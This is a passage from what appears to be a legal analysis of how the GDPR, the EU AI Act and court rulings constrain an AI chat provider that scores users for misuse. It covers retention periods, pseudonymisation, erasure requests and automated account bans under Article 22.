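Another ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence solely from profiling or personality traits. It rests on the principle that people should be judged by what they have done. The European Commission reads the ban as covering predictions of attempts and preparations too, so an estimate that Ines is preparing a fraud is the kind of prediction the ban addresses.

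The ban mainly concerns the police, but under the guidelines it can also apply to private companies that exercise public powers, act at the request of the police, or have a legal duty to assess customers for particular crimes, as banks do for money laundering. The guidelines exclude companies that profile customers for their normal operations and safety, as long as the purpose is not to predict a specific crime and any connection with crime is "purely accidental and secondary". This exclusion easily covers a spam score, but not a score for "probability of weapons planning", because the purpose of that score is to predict a crime.

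To rely on legitimate interests, the provider needs a specific purpose, but its case for exclusion from the ban is strongest if that purpose is not a specific crime. The provider can reduce this conflict by defining its purpose as finding particular conduct on its own service, such as requests for phishing material, without predicting what the user will do elsewhere. Presenting the score as a way to fight crime would weaken its position under both laws. Another part of FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts how the facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that its database served the interests of law enforcement. Like the CJEU in *Meta*, the Dutch regulator refused to accept fighting crime as a legitimate interest, and it fined the company more than €30 million in 2024.

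The provider also has an incomplete argument that its score is not based "solely" on profiling. The score starts from what the user actually asked for, but an automated evaluation of those requests is still profiling. Under the guidelines, the safest approach is for a person to assess objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, with the AI system only in support. The provider is close to this approach if a reviewer reads Ines's three requests and asks her what they are for, but much further from it if the system suspends her within a minute at a score of 0.9.

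Official tools also give reason for caution. FPF reports that OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to change the tool or stop using it.

The guidelines apply the AI Act's high-risk category to crime-risk systems intended for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. FPF's statement that a system outside the ban will be classified as high-risk is therefore too broad for a provider's internal score.

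An ordinary misuse score that uses relevant requests and leads to a proportionate response is therefore probably outside both bans. The following designs come closer:

- The provider shares its risk scores with insurers, employers or landlords, who then treat people worse in a context unrelated to their chats.
- It adds data on debts, family or social media activity to the score, although these have no clear connection with misuse of the assistant.
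- It permanently closes a user's email and storage accounts because of one minor breach in the chat assistant.
- It predicts fraud from a new user's nationality, age or address before the user has asked for anything suspicious.
- It scores its users for a particular crime because the police have asked it to, and no person checks the facts behind each result.

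## Limiting what is stored and for how long

The GDPR's rules on data minimisation and storage limitation set no retention period for records of misuse. A provider has to work out what the rules require for each item it stores, from whole conversations to a list of banned accounts.

### What each item is for

In *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?*, the ICO requires a service to show that its profiling tool uses only the data it needs and that no less intrusive option would work. Data that might be useful one day don't pass this test. In one of the ICO's examples, a service that plans to detect grooming writes down at the design stage why it needs each type of data, and schedules regular checks on whether it still does.

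For the invented provider, such a document might look like this. The periods are examples, and the provider would need evidence for each one.

| Item | Purpose | What less might do | Possible period and its justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chats | Finding patterns across requests | Excerpts, or flags alone | 30 days, if most patterns emerge within that time |
| Excerpts around a flag | Letting reviewers and the user check the flag | The flagged request with names masked | One year, the same as the flag |
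| Unconfirmed flags | Recognising repeated warning signs | A count for each type of misuse | One year, because older flags hardly affect a fading score |
| Risk score | Deciding how to treat the account now | A fresh calculation when needed | Never longer than the flags behind it |
| Violation record | Applying strikes and explaining a ban | The rule, date and outcome, without the chat | Two years, if offenders often reoffend within that time |
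| Device identifiers | Linking one person's accounts | Collection only after a first confirmed breach | 90 days, if most banned users return by then |
| Hashes of banned accounts | Recognising a banned user who registers again | A hash of the email address alone | The length of the ban, with a fixed maximum |

A hash is a code that a program computes from data such as an email address.

A provider can store too little, because Article 5(1)(c) also requires data to be adequate for their purpose. Suppose Ines mentions a training exercise at the start of a chat and asks ten messages later who approves payments. If the provider keeps only the later message, a reviewer is more likely to misjudge her. The stored excerpt should include her mention of the training exercise, but it can leave out the names of the finance staff.

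Device identifiers reveal less than chats do, but they can wrongly link different people, such as family members who share a computer. That is a reason to collect them only for accounts with a confirmed breach, even though the provider will then miss some links.

### When a score outlives the chat

Anthropic keeps some scores for much longer than the chats they describe. According to its page *How long do you store my data?*, if automated systems flag a consumer's chat as a breach of the usage policy, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers. Neither page explains the choice of seven years. Because an automated flag is enough to start both periods, they also apply to people flagged by mistake.

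An older rule, in Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, was broader. The company kept classification scores for seven years "for all products", and the rule did not mention a flag.

A company can have reasonable arguments for keeping a score after deleting the chat. A number reveals much less than a conversation about someone's debts, so deleting the text early is a form of minimisation. Old scores could help identify a user who misuses the service once a year, and they let the company compare its filters over time. The company might also keep scores in case of a lawsuit, since customers in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. But it can compare filters without account numbers, and the risk of a lawsuit hardly justifies keeping scores for people it never took action against.

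The main objection to keeping a risk score after deleting the chat is that nobody can then check the score. If a flag from 2026 counts against a user in 2031, the user can't point to the sentence that would clear them, and the provider can't recheck the text with a better filter. Deleting the chat also weakens the provider's legal position, because the provider must prove that its data are accurate and necessary.

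Old flags are also of little use for prediction. With the 90-day half-life from the earlier example, a flag keeps only 0.4% of its original weight after two years, when the chat would be deleted. At that example's rate of 1% wrong flags every 90 days, about 770,000 harmless users would have at least one wrong flag on record if flags were kept for two years, and about 2.45 million if they were kept for seven. Anthropic's published error rates are far lower, but wrong flags accumulate in any store of unreviewed flags.

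Keeping unreviewed flags for seven years is therefore hard to defend. It is easier to defend for confirmed breaches, provided that the reviewer writes a short explanation that remains after the chat is deleted. The hypothetical provider could delete all other scores along with their chats, or unlink them from the account and keep them as statistics.

### OpenAI's and Google's periods

The comparison below uses Anthropic's two pages, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

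| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days for business users, unless flagged | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Chats that raise concern | Up to 2 years if flagged | No fixed period; longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
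| Safety scores | Up to 7 years if the chat is flagged | No period stated | No fixed period; longer if preventing abuse requires it |

Google's three-year retention period is not directly comparable with Anthropic's two-year period, because Google also has people review chats to improve its products and disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them. However, deleting a reviewed chat does not shorten the three years.

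Anthropic's seven years is the longest retention period for safety data in the table, but it is also the only published period for scores. OpenAI and Google may delete their scores sooner or keep them longer. Anthropic isn't fully precise either, because it may keep any chat as long as necessary to combat breaches of its policy. A regulator would want to know who decides that such an exception applies and when that person must review it.

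### What courts have accepted

The CJEU ruled on a retention period in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023). Two people in Germany had their remaining debts cancelled after insolvency. The public insolvency register removed this information after six months, but SCHUFA, a private credit agency, kept its copy for three years under an industry code of conduct that the data protection authority had approved.

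The court held that SCHUFA could not rely on legitimate interests to store the data beyond the six months. German law cancels such debts so that people can return to economic life, and a private copy that still counted against them would undermine this. According to the court, longer storage affects people more and must meet stricter requirements. The approved code could not justify the longer storage, because a code may not depart from the conditions in Article 6.

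There is no public register of chatbot misuse, so the judgment doesn't give the invented provider a maximum period. But the provider still has to do the same weighing for each additional year, even if an industry code allowed seven years.

German courts have since declined to extend the judgment to other credit data. On 18 December 2025, the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about payment defaults that businesses had reported to SCHUFA. Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026) explains that agencies may keep such reports longer than comparable data from public registers. The court overturned a Cologne ruling against SCHUFA and sent the case back, according to heise's *Credit data storage*.

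Days later the higher regional court in Nuremberg applied the decision in *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025). Agencies may use standard periods if people can raise special circumstances. They normally delete the record of a default three years after the person has paid. The period falls to 18 months if the person paid within 100 days of the report and has no other negative entries. Trouble with renting a flat or opening a bank account does not shorten the period, because the court regards these as common effects of an entry.

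The invented provider could copy this structure, for example by keeping violation records for two years, halving the period after a single minor breach, and letting users argue for earlier deletion. The comparison is much weaker for risk scores because an unreviewed flag, unlike an unpaid bill, is a guess about what the user did.

The German cases also suggest that a provider needs evidence that old breaches still predict misuse. In a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, an appeal court found that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of a new one three years later. The provider could look for a similar effect among its own users. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of all users go on to serious misuse, compared with 1 in 50 users with a recent confirmed breach and 1 in 2,000 users whose confirmed breach was followed by two years without another.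 The old record still has some predictive value, because 1 in 2,000 is five times the overall rate. But 1,999 of every 2,000 people with such a record do not go on to serious misuse, which makes it hard to justify keeping records on all of them.

The CJEU also held in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that a social network may not combine and analyse all the data it has obtained about a person for targeted advertising, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. *The Data Brief*, from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, explains that the court found such indiscriminate use disproportionate.

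The ruling covers only advertising, but data minimisation applies to every purpose. A system that scored Ines on everything since her first message, and treated her questions about an illness like her questions about malware, would have both faults the court identified. A 90-day window and a list of excluded topics would address them.

### Reusing old records for a new score

A provider that decides to score its users usually has years of data already, which it collected for other reasons. Under Article 6(4), it may use them for a new purpose without consent or a specific law only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It has to consider the following:

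- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, and what users would expect
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for users
- which safeguards exist, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

In an example from the ICO, a service already records which users it has banned and which users others have blocked. It wants to use these records to calculate a reputation score that predicts who will break its rules. The service finds the old and new purposes closely linked, because both concern moderation, and expects the score to affect users much as its existing system does. The records contain no sensitive data, users would probably expect the new use, and the service already has human review, appeals and regular audits. It concludes that the purposes are compatible. It still has to choose a legal basis and consider how to update its privacy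 policy, which had not told users to expect a score.

The invented provider could follow this example if it built its score from confirmed breaches, but it would have a much weaker case for running a new scoring model over five years of stored chats. People wrote those chats to get answers, and many of the chats reveal health or beliefs. Someone could also lose an account over a question from years ago. The provider could instead tell users about the scoring and apply it only to chats written afterwards. This would avoid reusing old chats, although it would delay the first useful scores by some weeks.

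Training a filter on flagged chats is harder to judge. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it, although the company otherwise promised not to train on users' conversations without permission. The training has the same purpose as the original use, which is to detect misuse, and it affects each user little if the data contain no names or account numbers. The provider should still leave out chats that reviewers have cleared, unless it labels them as harmless examples. Using a misuse score for advertising would clearly fail the test, because the ICO treats advertising as incompatible with safety profiling.

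Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, processing for a compatible purpose needs no separate legal basis, but the ICO still wants the provider to identify one. The UK's 2025 Act treats some new purposes, including preventing crime, as compatible if the processing is necessary for them.

### What pseudonymised identifiers achieve

A provider can reduce the risk from stored data by replacing account numbers and email addresses with codes. For a list of banned users, a keyed hash works well. It combines the email address with a secret key to produce a code of fixed length. The same address always produces the same code, so the provider can recognise a banned user who registers again with that address without storing the address itself. Someone who stole a list of ordinary hashes could compute the codes for millions of known addresses and look for matches, but with keyed hashes they would also need the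 key. Neither kind of hash can identify a banned user who registers with a new email address.

The codes remain personal data for the provider. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the CJEU summarises in *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters it would do so.

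The court held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone. Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* concludes that the same dataset can be personal for one organisation and not for another. But the SRB still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters when it collected the data.

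The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The invented provider's coded scores are therefore subject to every rule on retention, access and erasure for as long as it holds the key. If the provider sends coded excerpts to a contractor for labelling, they may not be personal data for the contractor, but the provider must still tell users about the contractor. Chats also identify people through their content. Ines's excerpt would name the finance staff however well the provider disguised her account.

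A provider can replace account identifiers with codes so that its analysts can't see whose account they are studying, while a small team holds the key and looks up an account only when the evidence justifies it. The provider can also use the codes to limit how long flags can be linked to accounts. If it changes the key for its flags every 90 days and destroys each old key after a year, it can no longer use the codes to connect older flags to accounts. It would need a separate key for the ban list, and would still have to delete any text that identifies someone.

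### A banned user asks for deletion

Suppose reviewers conclude that Ines was preparing a fraud, and the provider bans her. She then asks the provider to erase everything it holds about her. Article 17 gives her this right in several cases, including when the provider no longer needs the data, has processed them unlawfully, or cannot show overriding grounds for processing them after she objects.

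Preventing misuse is not one of the exceptions in Article 17(3), which include legal obligations and legal claims. The provider can therefore keep a record for safety reasons only if none of the grounds for erasure applies. If Ines also objects, the burden of proof is on the provider, as the CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA case. The provider's answer might look like this:

| Item | Result | Reason |
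|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats and files | Delete | They served to provide an assistant that she can no longer use |
| The three flagged requests | Keep until the time for appeals and legal claims has passed | They are the evidence for the ban |
| Unconfirmed flags from other chats | Delete | The ban does not depend on them |
| Risk score | Delete | There is no longer an open account to monitor |
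| Violation record | Keep for two years | It explains the ban and identifies a repeat offence |
| Keyed hash of her email address | Keep for two years | It blocks a new registration |
| Device identifiers | Delete | The hash is the less intrusive way to enforce the ban |
| Invoices | Keep for as long as tax law requires | The provider has a legal obligation |

Before deleting the ordinary chats, the provider should ask Ines whether she wants to challenge the ban, because those chats may contain her defence. Article 18 allows her to have data preserved for a legal claim even if the provider no longer needs them. If she then proves that a client had hired her, the provider was wrong to confirm the breach. It would have to correct or erase the violation record and remove her hash from the ban list.

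The provider must also delete copies. It must tell anyone who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also remove the user's ordinary chats from the training data for its next filter. It is less clear whether it must retrain a filter already trained on them. Anthropic excludes deleted chats from future training of its Claude models but leaves the data in models it has already trained.

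A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data on schedule. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including some that users had deleted, for a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI's *Response to NYT data demands* describes its normal rule of deletion within 30 days, with an exception for legal and security reasons. A provider with European users can't simply treat such an order as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because the obligation must come from EU or member state law. It may be able to rely on the GDPR's exception for legal claims, but only for data that the case needs.

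In its answer to Ines, the provider should list what it has kept, with the reason and deletion date for each item. It must also tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

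## Judging whether an action counts as an automated decision

A risk score affects a user most when the provider acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits some actions that a machine takes alone, unless an exception applies. Under Article 22(1), the prohibition covers an action only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a decision about a person.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
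3. It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The prohibition applies even if no user invokes it, so the invented provider has to work out which of its enforcement actions count as automated decisions before it switches the system on. In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles let a company do more once an action meets the conditions, but the three conditions are unchanged, as Wiggin's *Automated decision making* sets out.

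### When a score is already a decision

The leading case on the first condition is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), C-634/21. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

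The data protection authority in Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA. OQ took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated probability, because the GDPR's recitals say that a decision may include a "measure". The second condition was met because a machine had produced the score by profiling. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore a decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in this way. The court did not ask whether a bank employee had signed the refusal.

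The court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds it difficult to apply. The same score is a decision if one bank relies on it alone, but perhaps not if another bank weighs it with other evidence. Yet the credit agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, however customers later use them.

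Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read the ruling narrowly. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider other factors too, so they think the judgment rests on a "questionable premise". They also reject the view that it affects every supplier of predictive AI. They are probably right about that, since the court tied its answer to scores that play a determining role. Their first point is weaker, because the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what lenders do in practice, not what they have agreed to do.

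### Passing a score to another team or company

Suppose the provider's detection team calculates Ines's score and its enforcement team decides whether to suspend her. Both teams belong to the same controller, which knows how it calculated the score and answers for the whole process, so the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU doesn't arise. A court would more naturally treat the score and the suspension as one decision and ask whether a person really made it.

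How closely the enforcement team follows the score would still matter. In the earlier example with repeated errors, only 7.5% of the accounts that the two-flag rule selected were misused. A team that examined those accounts properly would clear most of them. If the team instead suspends 98% of them, the score effectively determines the decision, even though a member of staff carries out each suspension.

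A score that goes to another business is closer to SCHUFA. For example, the provider might send misuse scores to a company that sells a letter-writing app built on the provider's model. If the company closes every user account with a score above 0.9, it relies on a number it can't explain. The provider would then probably be taking an automated decision about people with whom it has no contract. This assumes that the provider is the controller for the score, as it usually will be for its own misuse monitoring.

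The provider could reduce this risk by sending the company's staff the flagged requests to judge, instead of a score. It could also require customers by contract to consider other evidence, but should then check how often they depart from its assessment. Boardman and Lölfing's experience with credit contracts suggests that such clauses are common, but they did not protect SCHUFA.

If the provider cuts off the letter-writing company, Article 22 does not protect the company, because it covers decisions about people. It would protect a self-employed translator with an account in her own name. The case is harder if the provider tells the company to remove a particular user or lose access to the model, because the company formally makes the choice but the provider's flag has almost settled it.

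### The hidden restriction on Danny Mekić's account

The second and third conditions were central to a Dutch case about X, formerly Twitter. On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and doctoral student with a paid account, shared a news article about criticism of European plans to combat child abuse images. He quoted a warning that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find relatively few criminals. The post also contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged it, and his account and posts stopped appearing in searches.

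X did not tell Mekić about the restriction. He learned of it from other users who told him they couldn't find him, and on 13 October he asked X for the data behind it. Three days later X reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November, X answered his request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. Mekić went to court that month, and X did not identify the post that had caused the restriction until January 2024.

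X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court, rejected this argument on 4 July 2024. The relevant question was whether anyone had taken part in the decision to restrict this particular account. According to the court, human involvement begins only when a person with the power to change the restriction reviews it and considers all the relevant data.

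On this reasoning, a later review does not change how the original decision came about. If the invented provider's system suspends Ines within a minute and a reviewer reads her requests two days later, the reviewer can correct any mistake, but the system alone kept her out for those two days.

The court also found the effect significant. Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. The court also considered that if X had reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, he might have faced a criminal complaint in the United States and been refused entry there.

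This second reason is less convincing. In the same order, the court rejected Mekić's claim that X had reported him, because he had too little evidence. It was therefore counting a harm that had not been shown to have occurred. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give this some support, since their test is whether a decision has the potential to affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices. But almost any automated flag for a serious crime could lead to a report, so the third condition would exclude very little if that possibility were enough. The effect on Mekić's work is a firmer basis for the ruling.

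The court faulted X for not informing Mekić at the time and not answering his request properly, but not for restricting the account while it investigated. It accepted that the company has a responsibility to protect its platform. The court gave X a month to provide the missing information, including any reputation scores and the entries in Guano, X's log of actions taken on accounts, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The court therefore established that a hidden five-day restriction can meet all three conditions, but it did not decide whether an exception could have permitted the restriction.

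A day later the same court ruled that X had also broken the Digital Services Act by hiding the account without notice (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The data protection dispute continued because X blacked out large parts of the log before handing it over. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of X's trade secrecy claims. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X could leave out only employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026), van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the judgment applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it. Neither account describes a change to the finding that the restriction was an automated decision.

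### Rules that people wrote in advance

The Amsterdam court's answer to X does not mean that every automatic step is a new decision. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* gives the example of a tool that removes links to known child abuse pages. People have already judged each page and decided what to do with links to it, so in the ICO's view the tool only carries out their decision. A classifier that removes any post with a high enough violence score does take solely automated decisions, because it makes its own prediction about each post.

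X's filter relied partly on a list of words that people had presumably chosen, but nobody assessed Mekić's post before the filter acted on it. The ICO's view and the Dutch ruling are therefore compatible.

When a program uses the invented provider's list of banned users to block a new registration from the same email address, it is enforcing a human decision if reviewers imposed the original ban. If the system imposed that ban by itself, the block extends an automated decision.

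It is less clear whether bans under a strike system count as automated decisions. Suppose a reviewer confirms each of three breaches and a program then closes the account. Under the ICO's reasoning, this might not count, because people judged the conduct and set the penalty in advance. But a court could find that it does, because nobody considered whether this particular user should lose the account. The provider can avoid this uncertainty by having the reviewer who confirms the third breach also decide whether to close the account.

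### Deactivated drivers at Uber and Ola

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court decided three cases against ride-hailing companies, two against Uber and one against Ola (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). A driver who loses an account with either company loses the work that comes with it. The court required Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. In the case about deactivated Uber accounts, however, it accepted Uber's statement that its staff had investigated the drivers.

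A month later, UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported the opposite result for another group of drivers. The court treated their dismissals as automated decisions under Article 22 and gave Uber a week to restore their accounts. But Uber had not appeared to defend itself, so the default judgment is weak evidence of how its system worked.

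The appeal court, which ruled on 4 April 2023, examined the evidence more thoroughly. Four drivers had received messages saying that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, and Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the drivers lost significant income and that there had been no personal contact.

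Uber again argued that specialised staff had examined the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated. The effect was easy to regard as significant because the drivers lost income. The drivers' cases therefore depended mainly on the second condition. Uber's claim about human staff had succeeded in 2021, but it failed two years later because Uber could not substantiate it.

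The Ola appeal is closer to account-level monitoring. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. The Court of Appeal considered that such processing could be automated decision-making with significant effects, even if the driver kept the account. A score that reduces someone's access to work can therefore fall under Article 22 before it leads to a ban.

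The drivers largely won the appeals, as Lomas reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023). Uber then failed to comply fully. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The order concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK.

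### When losing an AI account is significant

Unlike an Uber driver, a chat assistant's user does not usually get customers from the provider. According to the ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, a ban can be significant for some users and not for others, depending on the service, the person and how that person uses the service. Financial loss is one sign that the effect is significant. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated system removes a video from a creator who lives mainly on income from videos. The removal significantly affects the creator, although it might hardly matter to someone who posts for fun.

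A Belgian court also considered the user's occupation. In 2021 Facebook's owner, Meta, deleted several of a politician's posts, put warnings on his page and reduced how many people saw it. Meta could show human involvement in only one of these measures. Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the Ghent Court of Appeal found that, of these measures, only the reduced reach affected him significantly enough for Article 22, because a politician depends on spreading political messages.

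The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines list the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, which satisfies the third condition by itself, whatever the user's job. An automatic ban that ends a paid subscription might therefore fall under Article 22 even if the user subscribed only for leisure. Free accounts also rest on a contract, so the argument could extend to them. The ICO appears to take a narrower view, since it accepts that a ban may have neither a legal nor a similarly significant effect on some users.

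The difference matters less as more people rely on AI accounts for work. A programmer may use an assistant all day, keep project files in it and connect it to software that stops working when the account closes. For that user, a ban is more like losing a workplace than losing a social media profile.

Many people could subscribe to a competitor within minutes, and the provider can argue that the programmer could too. But a new subscription would not restore the files, and an employer may have approved only one assistant. A competitor may also refuse the programmer if AI companies warn each other about suspected misusers.

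Wrong flags often fall on people such as security researchers and nurses, and are more likely to affect users who need the assistant for work. Suppose 20% of the invented provider's users depend on the assistant for work, but 40% of those it wrongly flags do. Of the 9,999 harmless users the two-flag rule selects when errors repeat, about 4,000 would lose a tool they need for work, twice as many as in a typical group of users that size.

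The provider usually cannot tell which users rely on the service for work. A paid plan or heavy use during office hours would be a clue, but a student may pay and a freelancer may use the free version. Analysing conversations to find out would mean more profiling, when the provider already has to justify the profiling it does. It is simpler and safer to treat every automatic suspension or ban of a person as significant, apart from very short interruptions.

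### Testing the invented provider's actions

The following table is for a system that acts on the score alone, so the first two conditions are met and only the third is open. The answers are judgement calls, because no court has ruled on most of these actions for a chat assistant.

| Action | Probably significant? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | No | The user's employer manages the account and sees the warning |
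| More cautious answers | No | They last for months and affect the user's work |
| Slower service | No | The user can no longer deliver paid work on time |
| Blocked feature | Depends on the feature | A programmer loses the coding tool, or a hobbyist loses image generation |
| Identity check | No, if it is quick | The user has no accepted document and stays locked out |
| Suspension | Yes | It lasts minutes, or the user has little use for the account |
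| Ban | Yes | The account is new, free and empty |
| Police report | Yes | Very little |

An action that falls outside Article 22 can still be unlawful. The Ghent court did not consider the warnings on the politician's page significant in themselves, but it found them unlawful partly because Meta had not properly informed users about its automated decisions. It also accepted that the warnings had probably damaged his reputation. Those warnings were on his page, whereas the invented provider would normally warn only the user. The ICO likewise expects prompts asking users to reconsider their behaviour to have less effect than bans.

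More cautious answers are difficult to assess because users may not notice them. If the assistant refuses a single request because of its content, the user can see the refusal and rephrase. But if it gives a nurse vaguer answers about drug doses for three months because of old flags, she may never learn that it treats her differently from her colleagues. Her situation resembles the hidden restriction on Mekić's account, but could last much longer. The provider should tell her about the restriction and end it automatically after a short period unless new evidence appears.

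Several mild measures can also have a serious effect together. An account with slow replies, no file uploads and no coding tool may be no more useful to a programmer than a suspended one. The provider should therefore assess the combined effect on the user.

An identity check can involve two decisions: whether to ask for a document, and what to do if software rejects it. Most users can provide a document in a few minutes, but a step the provider considers routine could permanently shut out a refugee without a valid passport, so a person should handle failed checks.

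Instead of suspending Ines's account automatically when her score reaches 0.9, the system could withhold its answer to her latest request and refer the account to a reviewer, who would decide within a few hours whether to suspend it. A short delay to one answer is unlikely to affect her significantly. The provider would lose little protection if the reviewer is available quickly, although a misuser could continue with other requests in the meantime.

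The ICO mentions both police reports and bans as actions more likely to be significant. A report does not by itself change the user's legal position, because the police decide what to do with it. But an investigation can harm an innocent person long before any court is involved, and the Amsterdam court gave weight to the mere possibility of a report. If the invented provider automatically reported every account the two-flag rule selects when errors repeat, it would report about 12 harmless people for each misuser.

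### California's shorter list

For the third condition, California's privacy regulations instead use a fixed list of decisions. From January 2027, businesses must meet special requirements when they use automated technology to replace human judgement in a "significant decision". The regulations define this as a decision that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, healthcare services, or opportunities or pay for employees and independent contractors. They do not cover other decisions, even those that affect someone just as seriously.

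The Uber drivers' deactivations would probably be on this list, because they ended opportunities for paid work. The restriction on Mekić's account would not be, and neither would a ban from the invented provider's assistant, even if Ines lost a client because of it. The provider would be denying her a tool, not deciding whether anyone hires her. If her employer dismissed her automatically because of the provider's score, the employer would be making a significant decision.

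A closed list is easier to apply because the provider does not have to find out how each user earns a living. But nearly all of the eight actions in the table would fall outside it, so a provider that designed its system for California alone would have to reassess those actions for users in Europe.

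## Finding an exception and making human review count

When an enforcement action meets the three conditions of Article 22(1), a provider in the EU may fully automate the decision only under an exception in Article 22(2): the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the user, a law authorises it, or the user has explicitly consented. An automatic ban for suspected misuse fits none of these well. The provider can instead have a person make the decision, but that person must do more than sign it.

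### Testing the exceptions on an automatic ban

The contract exception looks most promising when there are too many cases for staff to handle. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of job applications and may need software to filter out the irrelevant ones. The invented provider's one-flag rule selects 100,890 accounts in three months, which seems comparable. But the regulators also expect a controller to show that no less intrusive method would work, and requiring a second flag would reduce the queue to between 1,810 and 10,809 accounts. The provider can't justify doing without staff by citing a workload that its own careless threshold created.

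It is also awkward to argue that banning Ines is necessary to perform her contract, because she signed up for answers and a ban ends the contract. The argument is stronger when a script tries to open thousands of accounts an hour, because the provider has to decide on each registration before it enters into a contract, and no staff could keep up. It is also stronger when a thief is using a customer's API key, because the provider owes the customer a secure account and freezing the key protects them.

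To use the second exception, the provider needs a law that applies to it, authorises this kind of decision and contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law could cover, but a recital does not authorise anything by itself. The Digital Services Act's rule on suspending repeat offenders does not cover most chat assistants. A member state could pass a suitable law, but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that such a law must also respect the GDPR's principles and its rules on legal bases.

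Explicit consent requires a clear statement about the automated decision itself, so accepting the terms of service is not enough. Consent to automated bans also has the same weaknesses as consent to being scored. Consent could work for a narrower purpose. For example, if a reviewer has locked an account until its owner proves their identity, the owner could choose between an automatic check that takes a minute and a human check that takes a day.

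A provider that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the user obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The provider can therefore automate the initial decision, but must have a person available to intervene afterwards if the user asks.

### When sensitive data influence the decision

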